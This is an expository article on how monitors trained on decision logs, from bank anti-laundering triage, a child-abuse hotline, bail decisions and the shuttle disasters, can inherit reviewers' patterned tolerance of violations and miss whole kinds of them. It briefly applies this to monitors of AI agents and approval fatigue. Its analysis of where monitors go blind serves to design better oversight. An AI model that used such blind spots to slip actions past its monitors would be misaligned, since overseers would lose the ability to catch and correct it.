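# Whether Monitors Trained on Past Human Approvals Inherit Their Overseers' Tolerance

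## Learned monitors and the approvals they are trained on

A learned monitor is a model trained on examples to decide which actions, transactions or messages to flag, block or send to a person. Banks use such models to look for money laundering, online platforms to find posts that break their rules, and software companies to check what AI agents are about to do. The examples often come from decision logs, which record the choices of overseers: the analysts, moderators, clinicians and users who approve, reject or review such items. If the overseers had grown used to letting some violations pass, the log lists those violations as acceptable, and the model may learn to pass them too.

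### From an analyst's click to a silent model

A hypothetical bank trains a model on five years of its analysts' decisions. As is typical, the bank uses fixed rules to scan transfers and raise alerts. An analyst opens each alert and either closes it or escalates it, and an escalated case may lead to a suspicious activity report, which is filed with the authorities. Some systems add a third choice, to keep watching the account, as in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026). *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) cites figures of 95 to 98 percent for the share of alerts that prove unfounded, which is why banks want a model to reduce the number that analysts must review.

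In the second year, a rule raises an alert on a small import firm. Eleven people paid money into its account within a week, and the firm sent almost all of it abroad the day after. Someone reading the file afresh would have reason to suspect laundering. But the analyst has closed dozens of similar alerts and never heard of them again, and forty more are waiting. The analyst closes this one too. The log may not record why, because US rules do not require a financial institution to document a decision not to file a report, according to NCUA (2025), the federal regulator of credit unions.

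Three years later the bank trains its model. The import firm's alert and dozens like it are among many thousands of rows, each listing the amounts, the number of payers, the speed of the transfer abroad, and a label, which for these alerts is 0 for "closed". In the sixth year a different firm does the same thing, a rule raises an alert, and the model gives it a low score. The bank has set the system to drop low-scoring alerts before they reach the queue, so no analyst opens this one and the decision log has no entry for a later reviewer to question.

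### Scores, cutoffs and counts

The model in this example is a classifier. Each training example pairs a description of an item (its features) with a label, here 1 for "escalated" and 0 for "closed". Training repeatedly scores the examples between 0 and 1 and adjusts the model to bring the scores closer to the labels. With enough data, the score for a given type of item settles near the share of such items labeled 1. If analysts escalated 3 of every 100 alerts that looked like the import firm's, the model scores the next one at about 0.03, regardless of how many involved laundering. Someone then chooses a cutoff, and the monitor flags items that score above it. A lower cutoff catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

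Eddin and colleagues built a model of this kind on about a year of a real bank's data, covering roughly half a million alerted transfers among 400,000 accounts. Each transfer was labeled by whether it had formed part of a suspicious activity report. They trained on the oldest 60 percent of the period and tested on the latest 30 percent. They set each model's cutoff so that it flagged 20 percent of the unreported accounts, then measured the share of reported accounts it caught. The best model caught over 90 percent, so the bank could have dropped about four in five of its unfounded alerts. But the test counted as violations only the accounts that the bank's own investigators had reported. If the investigators had let some type of laundering pass, the test would have counted a model as correct for not flagging it.

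In a hypothetical set of 10,000 alerts, 400 are violations under the bank's written rules. The analysts escalate 300 of those and close the other 100, along with every acceptable alert.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, analysts escalated | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Violation, analysts closed | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Acceptable, analysts closed | 1,920 | 7,680 | 9,600 |

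The catch rate is the share of true violations that a monitor or an overseer flags or rejects. The analysts catch 300 of 400, or 75 percent, so their tolerance rate, the share of true violations they let pass, is 25 percent. A tester who trusts the analysts' labels would find that the model catches 270 of 300 violations, or 90 percent. Against the written rules, it catches 290 of 400, or 72.5 percent. The false alarm rate, the share of acceptable items that the model flags, is 1,920 of 9,600, or 20 percent. (Banks' figure of 95 to 98 percent is instead the share of all alerts that are unfounded.) The same tester would also count as false alarms the 20 violations that the model flagged but the analysts let pass, and might raise the cutoff to get rid of them.

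The 100 tolerated cases could reflect either uniform or patterned leniency. If leniency is uniform, the analysts let every kind of violation pass at the same rate, here one in four. If it is patterned, they let some kinds pass much more often than others. For example, they might catch nearly every forged invoice but close nearly every case like the import firm's. The table fits patterned leniency better, since the model flags the tolerated violations exactly as often as it flags acceptable alerts.

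### Standards, labels and overrides

The written standard is the rule as a policy, guideline or law states it. For example, Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) says that US banks have a duty to report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect unlawful activity. The practised standard is the rule as overseers apply it, which an outsider can only infer from their decisions. A model trained only on a decision log learns the practised standard.

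Analysts can be stricter or more lenient than the written rule. Under the same guidance, institutions need not file a report solely because a transaction is close to $10,000, the threshold for a separate currency report, so an analyst who escalated every such transaction would be stricter than the rule. "Reason to suspect" is also loose enough that two careful analysts can disagree while both follow it, so a closed alert is not by itself evidence of tolerance. To detect tolerance, a bank needs an audit sample, which is a random selection of items, including approved ones, that someone judges afresh against the written standard.

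A decision label records what an overseer decided, while an outcome label records what later happened, such as a chargeback on a card payment or an injury to a patient. The field's terminology can hide this difference. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), which applies machine learning to insurance claims under Norwegian law, assigns its training classes from "final investigation outcomes", but a claim counts as laundering if the investigation ended in a report to the authorities, which is an investigator's decision. If investigators dropped their suspicion of laundering, the claim enters the data as fraud or as a fraud investigation that found too little to report.

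Money laundering offers few outcome labels to use instead of human approvals. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a transaction simulator that AI Sweden built with staff of the banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank. The paper explains that even when a case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely learns of it promptly, if at all. It also describes how investigators may wrongly close a case, which labels a violation as benign in the data, or, when faced with a stream of unfounded alerts, may flag one merely out of caution. Items that overseers approve are often the least likely to be checked later, a problem researchers call selective labels.

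Some logs record overrides, which are human decisions that go against a system's recommendation. An override can be more lenient or stricter than the recommendation. A clinician who overrides a drug alert lets the order through, while a reviewer who overrides an automatic approval stops it. Lenders have separate names for the two. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* defines a low-side override as one that treats an application more favourably than the algorithm did, and a high-side override as one that treats it less favourably. A count that doesn't separate the two kinds therefore can't measure tolerance. If a developer codes every override as a mistake by the system, the clinician's overrides will make a monitor more lenient and the reviewer's will make it stricter.

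### How violations come to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger launch is the best-known account of how competent people come to accept departures from their own standard. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated departures from its standard as normal because nothing bad has followed.

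The departure in this case was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. No review before the next flight considered the damage. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA's highest pre-launch review relied on that margin of about five percent to accept that some erosion might occur and clear the next flight.

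In January 1985, on the coldest shuttle launch up to then, gas got past a primary O-ring in one of the main booster joints for the first time. Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". That April, an O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a formal launch constraint in response, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Mulloy later agreed with a commissioner who suggested that the criteria for flight had gone up as experience of erosion went up.

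NASA's formal rules grew stricter in these years, but its launch decisions did not change. In December 1982 it had reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle, and the constraint of 1985 was stricter still. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains the unchanged decisions by how the danger signs looked at the time. They were mixed, since a clean flight often followed a damaged one and engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others came so often that engineers took them as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA's leniency was patterned and did not extend to every problem. For instance, NASA halted flights over a cracked fuel duct to the main engine.

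The same thing happened with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that in both cases the first decision to accept the damage set a precedent. After that, engineers counted each new incident as part of their experience. The board compared this experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger deviations.

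Accounts differ on how well anyone understood the danger. The Challenger commission thought that Thiokol and NASA had accepted growing risks, apparently because earlier flights had returned safely, and commission member Richard Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia board rejected the comparison as hindsight, because a player of Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's staff, who weighed one launch at a time, did not see their position that way. Vaughan, too, had at first expected to find misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan instead found in the archives a clear decision process that NASA consistently followed. Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

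If Vaughan is right, doubtful approvals are hard to remove from training data. People who knowingly break a rule may leave traces that help a reviewer find the approvals in question, such as an evasive note or a missing signature, but a doubtful approval that was sincere and followed procedure looks like any other. Vaughan's finding also complicates the contrast between written and practised standards, because NASA departed from its written design requirements through waivers that its written procedures allowed.

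The O-ring history also contained both kinds of label, in the launch decisions and the inspections of recovered boosters. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had heat damage to the rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. On the night before the launch, managers compared temperatures only among the damaged flights, where no pattern appears. A model trained on the launch decisions would probably have learned that O-ring damage was no reason to stop a launch. One trained on the inspections might have learned that cold was dangerous, though two dozen flights are not much to learn from.

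A bank cannot inspect its closed alerts in this way. Nobody complains when laundered money leaves unnoticed, so an analyst can infer even less from a year without complaints than NASA could from a safe landing. Tolerance can also have causes other than normalization. An analyst may close alerts to clear the queue, and people who supervise AI agents may click through permission requests they have stopped reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. The log can show the same approval whatever the reason.

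### Inheritance, drift and direction

The worry about learned monitors combines three claims that can be true or false separately. One of them, inheritance, is that the model copies the tolerance in its labels. The bank's model did this with the import firm's pattern, but other models may not. Scattered mistakes by analysts may partly cancel out in training, and a bank can lower the cutoff or add labels from another source. The direct test compares the model's tolerance rate with the overseers' on the same audit sample, separately for each kind of violation, because an average could hide a kind that the model never flags.

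Drift is the claim that the tolerance grows over successive retrainings. A model could inherit a tolerance rate of 25 percent and stay there without drifting. For retraining itself to increase the tolerance, the monitor has to affect its own future labels, for example because the alerts it drops never reach an analyst, or because analysts close cases more readily when they see a low score. Before the Challenger accident, the standard NASA applied in practice loosened with no model involved, so labels can become more lenient between trainings, but we can't tell from this case whether a monitor would speed that up. Testing this requires comparing several versions of the same monitor on a fixed audit sample.

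The claim about direction is that the change runs towards permissiveness, but it could easily run towards strictness. Analysts who fear blame for a missed case may escalate more each year, and if a bank retrains a monitor on their decisions, the monitor would flag more and more harmless transfers. The shuttle inquiries are poor evidence of which direction is more common, because governments set up such inquiries after disasters and seldom after years of needless caution.

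## How a decision log becomes training data

Turning the hypothetical bank's decision log into training labels discards much of the information that would help someone tell a tolerated violation from a harmless transfer.

### From decisions to labels

Analysts only review what some rule or model has flagged. Suppose the 10,000 alerts in the earlier table came from a million transfers, and the other 990,000 included 600 more violations that no rule flagged. The analysts escalated 300 of the 1,000 violations, closed 100, and never saw the other 600.

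The bank must now decide how to label the transfers that nobody reviewed. The usual shortcut is to label them acceptable because nobody objected. In that case, 700 of the 1,000 violations are labeled 0 in the training data, although the analysts approved only 100 of them. A model that copied these labels perfectly would let 70 percent of violations pass, compared with the analysts' tolerance rate of 25 percent. The difference comes from gaps in the rules, so stricter analysts would not remove it. If the bank instead leaves out the unreviewed transfers, the model learns only from the kinds of transfer that raise alerts and must extrapolate to score anything else.

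The same problem occurs in medicine. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients they have selected, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which deals with predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, traces this problem to 1983 work by Begg and Greenes on "verification bias".

Some rows in a decision log record outcomes that the reviewer did not choose. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a hotline for suspected child abuse or neglect decide whether to send a social worker to investigate each report. But regulations require an investigation of some reports, including those of sexual abuse, whatever the call worker thinks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of the hotline, excluded these reports, which made up 19 percent of the data,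 and then 19 percent of the remainder, which concerned investigations already open. A developer who trained a model on the raw log would have treated all of these as call workers' judgments.

Even a real decision can be ambiguous. An analyst who closes an alert may have decided that the transfer is fine, decided that it breaks the rule but isn't worth acting on, or had no time to look. All three become a 0 in the training data. An analyst who closed alerts for lack of time may go back to escalating them when the queue shrinks, but a model trained on those closures will keep applying the standard of the busy months.

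The hotline's decisions are ambiguous in the same way. Call workers screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after the county gave them a risk-scoring tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is probably because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow. A worker may therefore have screened out a report because it showed no sign of danger or because it was less urgent than the others that week. A worker who went against the tool's score may still have trusted it but given more weight to a recent investigation or to something the caller said.

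Developers can add to the confusion by reusing labels made for another purpose. *Judging facts, judging norms* describes how people use systems built on factual labels, such as what a video contains, to judge whether someone broke a rule. Asking reviewers for a reason, as hospital software often does when a clinician overrides a drug alert, helps only as far as the reasons are accurate.

Logs also seldom record the rule in force or the reviewer's workload. In August 2016, the county introduced its tool along with a rule that workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the reports with the highest predicted risk. Workers screened in 58 percent of such reports before the change and 71 percent afterwards. If a developer pools both periods without recording the rule, similar reports carry different labels and nothing in the training data explains the difference. A later analysis by Fogliato,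 De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, adjusted for the month, the type of allegation and the call worker, since some workers are more lenient than others, but it had no measure of how many calls were waiting.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A model can be trained on outcomes instead of unreliable decision labels, but past decisions also determine which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains this with bail. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether the defendant would fail to return to court. Only released defendants can fail to return, so the data don't show what jailed defendants would have done.

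Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files. Judges release 70 of them, and 7 of those fail to appear. The judges detain the other 30 because of something they notice in the courtroom that isn't in the file, and 12 of these would have failed to appear. If all 100 were released, 19 percent would fail to appear, but a model trained on the released defendants learns a rate of 10 percent. With *Y* = 1 for a failure to appear, *X* for the recorded features and *D* = 1 for release, the model estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), but the judge needs P(*Y* = 1 | *X*).

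Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by using differences between judges. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one 80, with cases assigned more or less at random. A tester takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the ten that the model scores as riskiest, and compares the failures among the remaining 80 with those among the stricter judge's 80. All of these defendants were released, so their outcomes are known. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who also compared judges with an algorithm at equal release rates, found that the algorithm could substantially outperform a judge working alone. The method can't test the model on defendants whom even the lenient judge detains.

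For a monitor, it matters which decisions lack recorded outcomes. In bail, outcomes are missing for the defendants judges detained, so the data can show leniency, as when a released defendant disappears, but not needless strictness. At the hotline, outcomes come only from reports that workers screen in, so the data can show that an investigation was unnecessary but not that someone let a dangerous case go, unless another call comes in about the same child. The bank's closed alerts resemble the hotline's screened-out reports, so in both settings outcome data are weakest for the cases that would reveal tolerance.

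Weighting can close some of the gap. If workers investigate one in twenty reports of some type, an analyst can count each investigated report twenty times. This works only if every type of case has some chance of being investigated, which statisticians call the positivity assumption. The recorded features must also account for the workers' choices. If a decision-maker saw information that the data don't contain, the data may only narrow an algorithm's error rates to a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for certain ways of counting errors, and gets single values only by assuming both conditions. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty as evaluation data coming from the same decision system that people hope to improve.

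### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

If call workers never screen in a certain type of report for investigation, perhaps they all know that it is harmless. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using that knowledge to fill in the missing outcomes. They first train a model to predict the workers' decisions, which is possible because the log has a decision for every report. If the predicted chance of a screen-in is below 5 percent, they add the report to the training data as if it were known to be harmless. They then train a second model on these reports and the investigated ones, whose real outcomes are known.

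The researchers tested this on the hotline's records from 2010 to 2014, which covered 83,311 referrals (the county's word for the case a call opens) about 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days. The added labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because the first model was confident about very few screen-outs. The researchers then altered the data so that workers screened out far more reports and were always right to do so. A model trained only on observed outcomes now did poorly on the screened-out reports, and the added labels largely fixed this. The result shows that the method can pass on experts' knowledge where they have it, but not whether they have it, because the researchers had written the correct answers themselves. They left misconceptions shared by the experts to future work.

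De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, took up that question and refined how agreement is estimated. Usually only one worker handles each report, and a worker on night shifts may see most reports of a certain kind, so a confident prediction could reflect one person's habit. Their method calculates how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions were given slightly more weight. It counts a case as agreed only if no worker has much influence on the prediction, or if the influence is spread over many workers who mostly push the same way. The training label is the experts' decision in agreed cases and the observed outcome in all others.

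Researchers simulated 20 experts deciding which emergency patients need priority, using real patients' vital signs, to see what happens when experts share a bias. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who does not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Simulated bias | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Trained on merged labels |
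|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts screen out all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All experts screen out 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All experts screen out all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The merged labels withstand a strong bias if some disagreement remains, because the predictions do not reach the 95 percent certainty that counts as agreement. A model trained on decisions alone, like the bank's, does much worse than the outcome model in every row. When the bias is total, the merged labels also contain most of it.

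Shared tolerance can easily be that complete. In the earlier example, the bank's analysts escalated 3 of every 100 alerts that looked like the import firm's. That is below 5 percent, so the method would treat the closures as expert consensus and add them to the training data as harmless. The check for individual influence wouldn't help, because the whole team shares the habit, as it did at NASA. If analysts were instead uniformly lenient, letting one in four obvious violations of every kind pass, their decisions on those cases would be too mixed to count as agreement.

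Nobody can tell from the log alone which reading of the 3 percent is right. The same figure would appear if only 3 in 100 such alerts involved laundering and the analysts caught every one. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the link between consistency and correctness "cannot be tested" on records of human decisions without further assumptions. As a warning sign, they suggest checking whether the merged labels change how often the model selects members of some group. In the simulations, the gap between women and men moved by 59 percentage points under the total bias and by 10 to 21 under the milder ones. To detect tolerance this way, a bank would have to know which kind of transfer to compare with the rest, and it is unlikely to think of checking a kind of violation that everyone has stopped noticing.

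A bank could merge its analysts' decisions in one direction only, accepting agreed escalations as labels but not agreed closures. Merging would then not add the analysts' shared tolerance to the data, but the closed alerts would still have no trustworthy label.

Their results on real hotline data give a reason not to discard experts' decisions altogether. Among 46,544 referrals, a model trained on workers' decisions was much better than one trained on placements at finding cases where a social worker later confirmed the allegations or the family received services, but worse at predicting placements. A model trained on the merged labels kept most of both strengths. So the workers had recognized kinds of risk that placement doesn't capture. But the researchers could score the models only on reports that workers had screened in, which leaves out any danger the workers had learned to overlook.

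### When overrides carry information

The hotline also provided an accidental test of whether people can tell when a model is wrong. The county's Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores each referral from 1 to 20 based on records of past welfare contact, criminal justice involvement and similar data. For some time after August 2016, a fault made database queries return zeros for some of these inputs, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, including the period before the tool was introduced.

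The workers relied on more than the displayed score. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. More than half of the screened-in referrals whose displayed scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other screened-in referrals. The tool also marked referrals covered by the supervisor rule as "mandatory". Workers screened in 66 percent of all referrals with this mark, but 57 percent of those that had it by mistake.

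Fogliato and colleagues reanalyzed the episode with a regression on 12,680 referrals from before the tool and 10,946 from after. For a given correct score, the odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was accurate. However, referrals with scores that were too low were also riskier than others with the same correct score, so the workers may have been responding to danger that neither score captured. Responding to it would still reflect well on the workers, who could hear the call and open the underlying records. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, and workers trained with it from the start might do less well.

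The study's evidence is strongest for overrides in the strict direction, where workers investigated a report despite a reassuring score. But a monitor inherits tolerance from lenient overrides, where a person lets through something the system flagged. The study has little evidence on these, because only 41 referrals had the mandatory mark by mistake. The regression suggests that workers tended to go along with the mistaken mark, though the numbers are too small to be sure. And when a worker screened out a flagged referral, no investigation followed to show whether the worker was right.

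Bail judges did much worse than the call workers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. Courts there assign cases almost at random, which let the researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released and compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than they would have by overriding at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

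The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked well. An override can therefore be a correction or noise, depending on who made it. A developer could give more weight to the better reviewers, but would first have to find them. In Angelova and colleagues' data, the skilled judges were about as experienced as the others and had similar demographics and political affiliations, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. The researchers could identify them only because cases were assigned almost at random and released defendants' conduct was on record.

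## What a model learns from lenient labels

If a bank cannot tell which of its reviewers are better, it has to train its model on all of their decisions. How much tolerance the model inherits depends on how often the reviewers let violations pass, and even more on whether that rate varies by type of violation.

### The label formula

Take a group of alerts with the same recorded features, *x*. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of them that are violations under the written standard, *m*(*x*) the overseers' tolerance rate for these alerts, and *f*(*x*) their false alarm rate. Suppose there are 100 such alerts, with *p* = 0.5, *m* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.1. The overseers escalate 30 of the 50 violations and 5 of the 50 acceptable alerts. So 35 of the 100 carry the label 1, and a well-trained model gives the next alert of this kind a score of 0.35. In general, the labels teach the score

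*p*(*x*)(1 − *m*(*x*)) + (1 − *p*(*x*))*f*(*x*).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this for labels whose chance of being wrong may depend on both the item and its true class. The proof assumes that *m* + *f* is less than 1. If the sum were exactly 1, overseers would escalate violations and acceptable items at the same rate, and the labels could not be used to tell them apart.

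The formula describes an ideal model with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit any pattern. Real models can do worse. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio in which standard training could leave simple linear models performing close to random guessing, even though every label had the same chance of being wrong.

### Uniform leniency

Suppose that overseers never reject an acceptable item (*f* = 0) and let 40 percent of every kind of violation pass (*m* = 0.4). The learned score is then 0.6*p*. A developer who wants to flag items that are more likely than not to be violations (*p* > 0.5) would choose a cutoff of 0.5. But 0.6*p* reaches 0.5 only when *p* is at least 0.83, so the monitor passes items with *p* between 0.5 and 0.83. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 fixes this. If overseers let more than half of violations pass, no score can reach 0.5, and a monitor with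 that cutoff flags nothing.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive the corrected cutoff for any constant error rates. It is (1 − *m* + *f*)/2, which gives 0.3 here and 0.35 for the 100 alerts above. A developer can get the same effect by training the model with a larger penalty for missing an escalated item than for flagging a closed one. With *m* = 0.4 and *f* = 0, the penalties should be in the ratio 7 to 3. On artificial data, their methods stayed above 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels corrupted.

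Some monitors need no correction. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the case where *f* = 0, in which a label of 1 is reliable but an item labeled 0 could belong to either class. Medical records, for example, list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient is free of. If leniency is uniform, it multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. A bank that sends its analysts the 500 highest-scoring alerts each week would pick the same 500 as with perfect labels. The bank would need to know *m* only if it used a fixed cutoff instead. The labels don't supply *m*, but *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (Haddad, 2022) suggests training on the noisy labels and collecting a small clean sample to set the cutoff.

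Careless labeling does less harm than tolerant labeling. Menon and colleagues show that if reviewers mislabel violations and acceptable items equally often, and less than half the time, a cutoff of 0.5 still gives the right decisions, even when the error rate varies from item to item. For example, with *m* = *f* = 0.3, an item with *p* = 0.5 still scores 0.5. The result holds only for a cutoff of 0.5. A monitor meant to flag anything with a *p* of at least 0.2 would need a cutoff of 0.38 under the same error rates, and if those rates varied between items, the cutoff would have to vary too.

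Overseers may also be most lenient when they are unsure. Suppose they let 60 percent of violations pass among alerts with *p* = 0.5, but only 10 percent among alerts with *p* = 0.9. The scores are then 0.20 and 0.81, so the alerts keep their order and a lower cutoff again recovers the borderline cases. Bekker and Davis describe a general version of this result, which holds as long as the tolerance rate never rises as violations become more obvious.

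### Patterned leniency

Now suppose there are two types of violation. Overseers let 10 percent of type A pass (*m* = 0.1) and 90 percent of type B (*m* = 0.9), and *f* is still 0.

| Item | True chance of violation | Tolerance rate | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, probable violation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Type A, probably acceptable | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Type B, probable violation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
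| Type B, probably acceptable | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

The model ranks the probable type B violation below the type A item that is probably fine. A cutoff of 0.08, low enough to catch the type B violation, would also flag every type A item with a *p* above about 0.09. So no single cutoff gives the right decisions for both types.

A bank that corrected only for its average tolerance could make its monitor worse. If half of all violations are of each type, the average rate is 0.5, and the formula for uniform leniency gives a cutoff of 0.25. At that cutoff the monitor flags type A items with a *p* as low as 0.28, but still no type B items, because their scores can't exceed 0.1. The correction therefore adds false alarms for the type of violation analysts already catch, without flagging any of the type they tolerate.

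A model with poorer data might do better. If the recorded features don't distinguish the two types, and the types are equally common among the violations in every group of similar alerts, the model learns a score of 0.5*p* for every alert, and the cutoff of 0.25 is exactly right. A model can learn patterned leniency only if it can recognize the pattern. Adding features generally makes a monitor more accurate, but can also let it learn more precisely what its overseers ignore.

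If the bank knew both types and both rates, it could use two cutoffs, 0.45 for type A and 0.05 for type B. But it can't infer the rates from the labels. Any set of scores, like the import firm's 3 percent, is consistent with overseers who caught every violation, because *m* could be zero everywhere and *p* equal to the score. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) makes the same point, calling error rates that vary by item "unidentifiable" without some further constraint.

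Researchers therefore add constraints. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that the labels determine both *p* and the catch rate if each follows a logistic curve (a smooth S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the features) and the two curves have different weights. This assumption may be reasonable for patients who are less likely to see a doctor when their symptoms are mild. It is harder to defend for a team of analysts who have learned to close one kind of alert, because their tolerance might jump from 10 to 90 percent as soon as they recognize it.

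Statistical tests can also check whether the catch rate is constant. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) tries such tests on data with known true labels, after hiding some of the positive labels either at a constant rate or at rates that depended on the features. But since a constant catch rate of 100 percent fits any labels, these tests must also assume something about *p*. A bank would have to justify that assumption with knowledge from outside the log.

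Most methods for noisy labels assume the easier case of uniform error rates. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls this assumption standard and says it has worked in practice even where error rates may vary between items. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) says the equivalent assumption for positive and unlabeled data often fails in the real world. Both can be right, since a method that handles moderate variation may still fail when overseers tolerate nearly all of one kind of violation.

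### Judging facts and judging violations

The formula shows what an ideal model would learn. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a 2023 study by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, tested what real models learn from stricter and more lenient labels for the same items. The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. A dog, for example, broke the pet code if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

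For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. They recruited a total of 3,373 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group reported whether each of the three features was present in an item, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant reported any of the features. Another group saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Twenty people labeled each item in each condition.

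People who judged violations were more lenient than people who described features, though logically the two methods should agree. The judges' average share of "violation" labels was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and pets, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. When the judges then said which features were present, they reported 11 of the 12 less often than the describers did. Another group of describers was told the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, but not the rule. Their answers still differed from the judges', so missing context doesn't explain the gap.

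The two conditions produced significantly different labels for 37.8 percent of all meals. The figure rose to 63 percent for meals that were hard to call, meaning those that describers themselves disagreed about. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone.

They then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the judges' verdicts as the correct answers. Models trained on descriptions were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40 percent label noise or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. For the forum comments, switching to the judges' labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent from switching to a larger model.

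Balagopalan and colleagues worry mainly about harshness. A school that trained a dress-code monitor on descriptions would punish students whom human judges would have let off. But the same results show that models trained on judgments learned the judges' leniency. Whether that is a fault depends on which standard is correct. If a code literally forbids any large dog, the judges were tolerating violations, and the models trained on their judgments learned to do the same. If the code leaves room for discretion, the judges applied it properly and the models trained on descriptions were too strict. The experiment can't settle this, because no one had an independent standard for what counts as a "large" dog.

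This leniency appeared without any of the usual causes of normalization. The participants had no backlog and no history of approving similar items, and they judged strangers' photographs under an invented rule. So a decision log used to train a monitor may be more lenient than the literal rule from its first day. The leniency also differed between codes, though most of it may be the kind that grows with doubt, which a lower cutoff can largely undo. The gap might be larger or smaller for professional reviewers, or for more typical items, since the researchers deliberately chose items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present.

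Automated essay scoring is a similar case, with trained raters as the overseers. Testing companies train scoring software on essays that people have already marked. Some of those people mark more severely than others or give nearly everyone a middling score, a habit called centrality. In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used ratings from a large writing assessment to study these habits and concluded that the software may reproduce them. This is some evidence that models inherit severity as well as tolerance.

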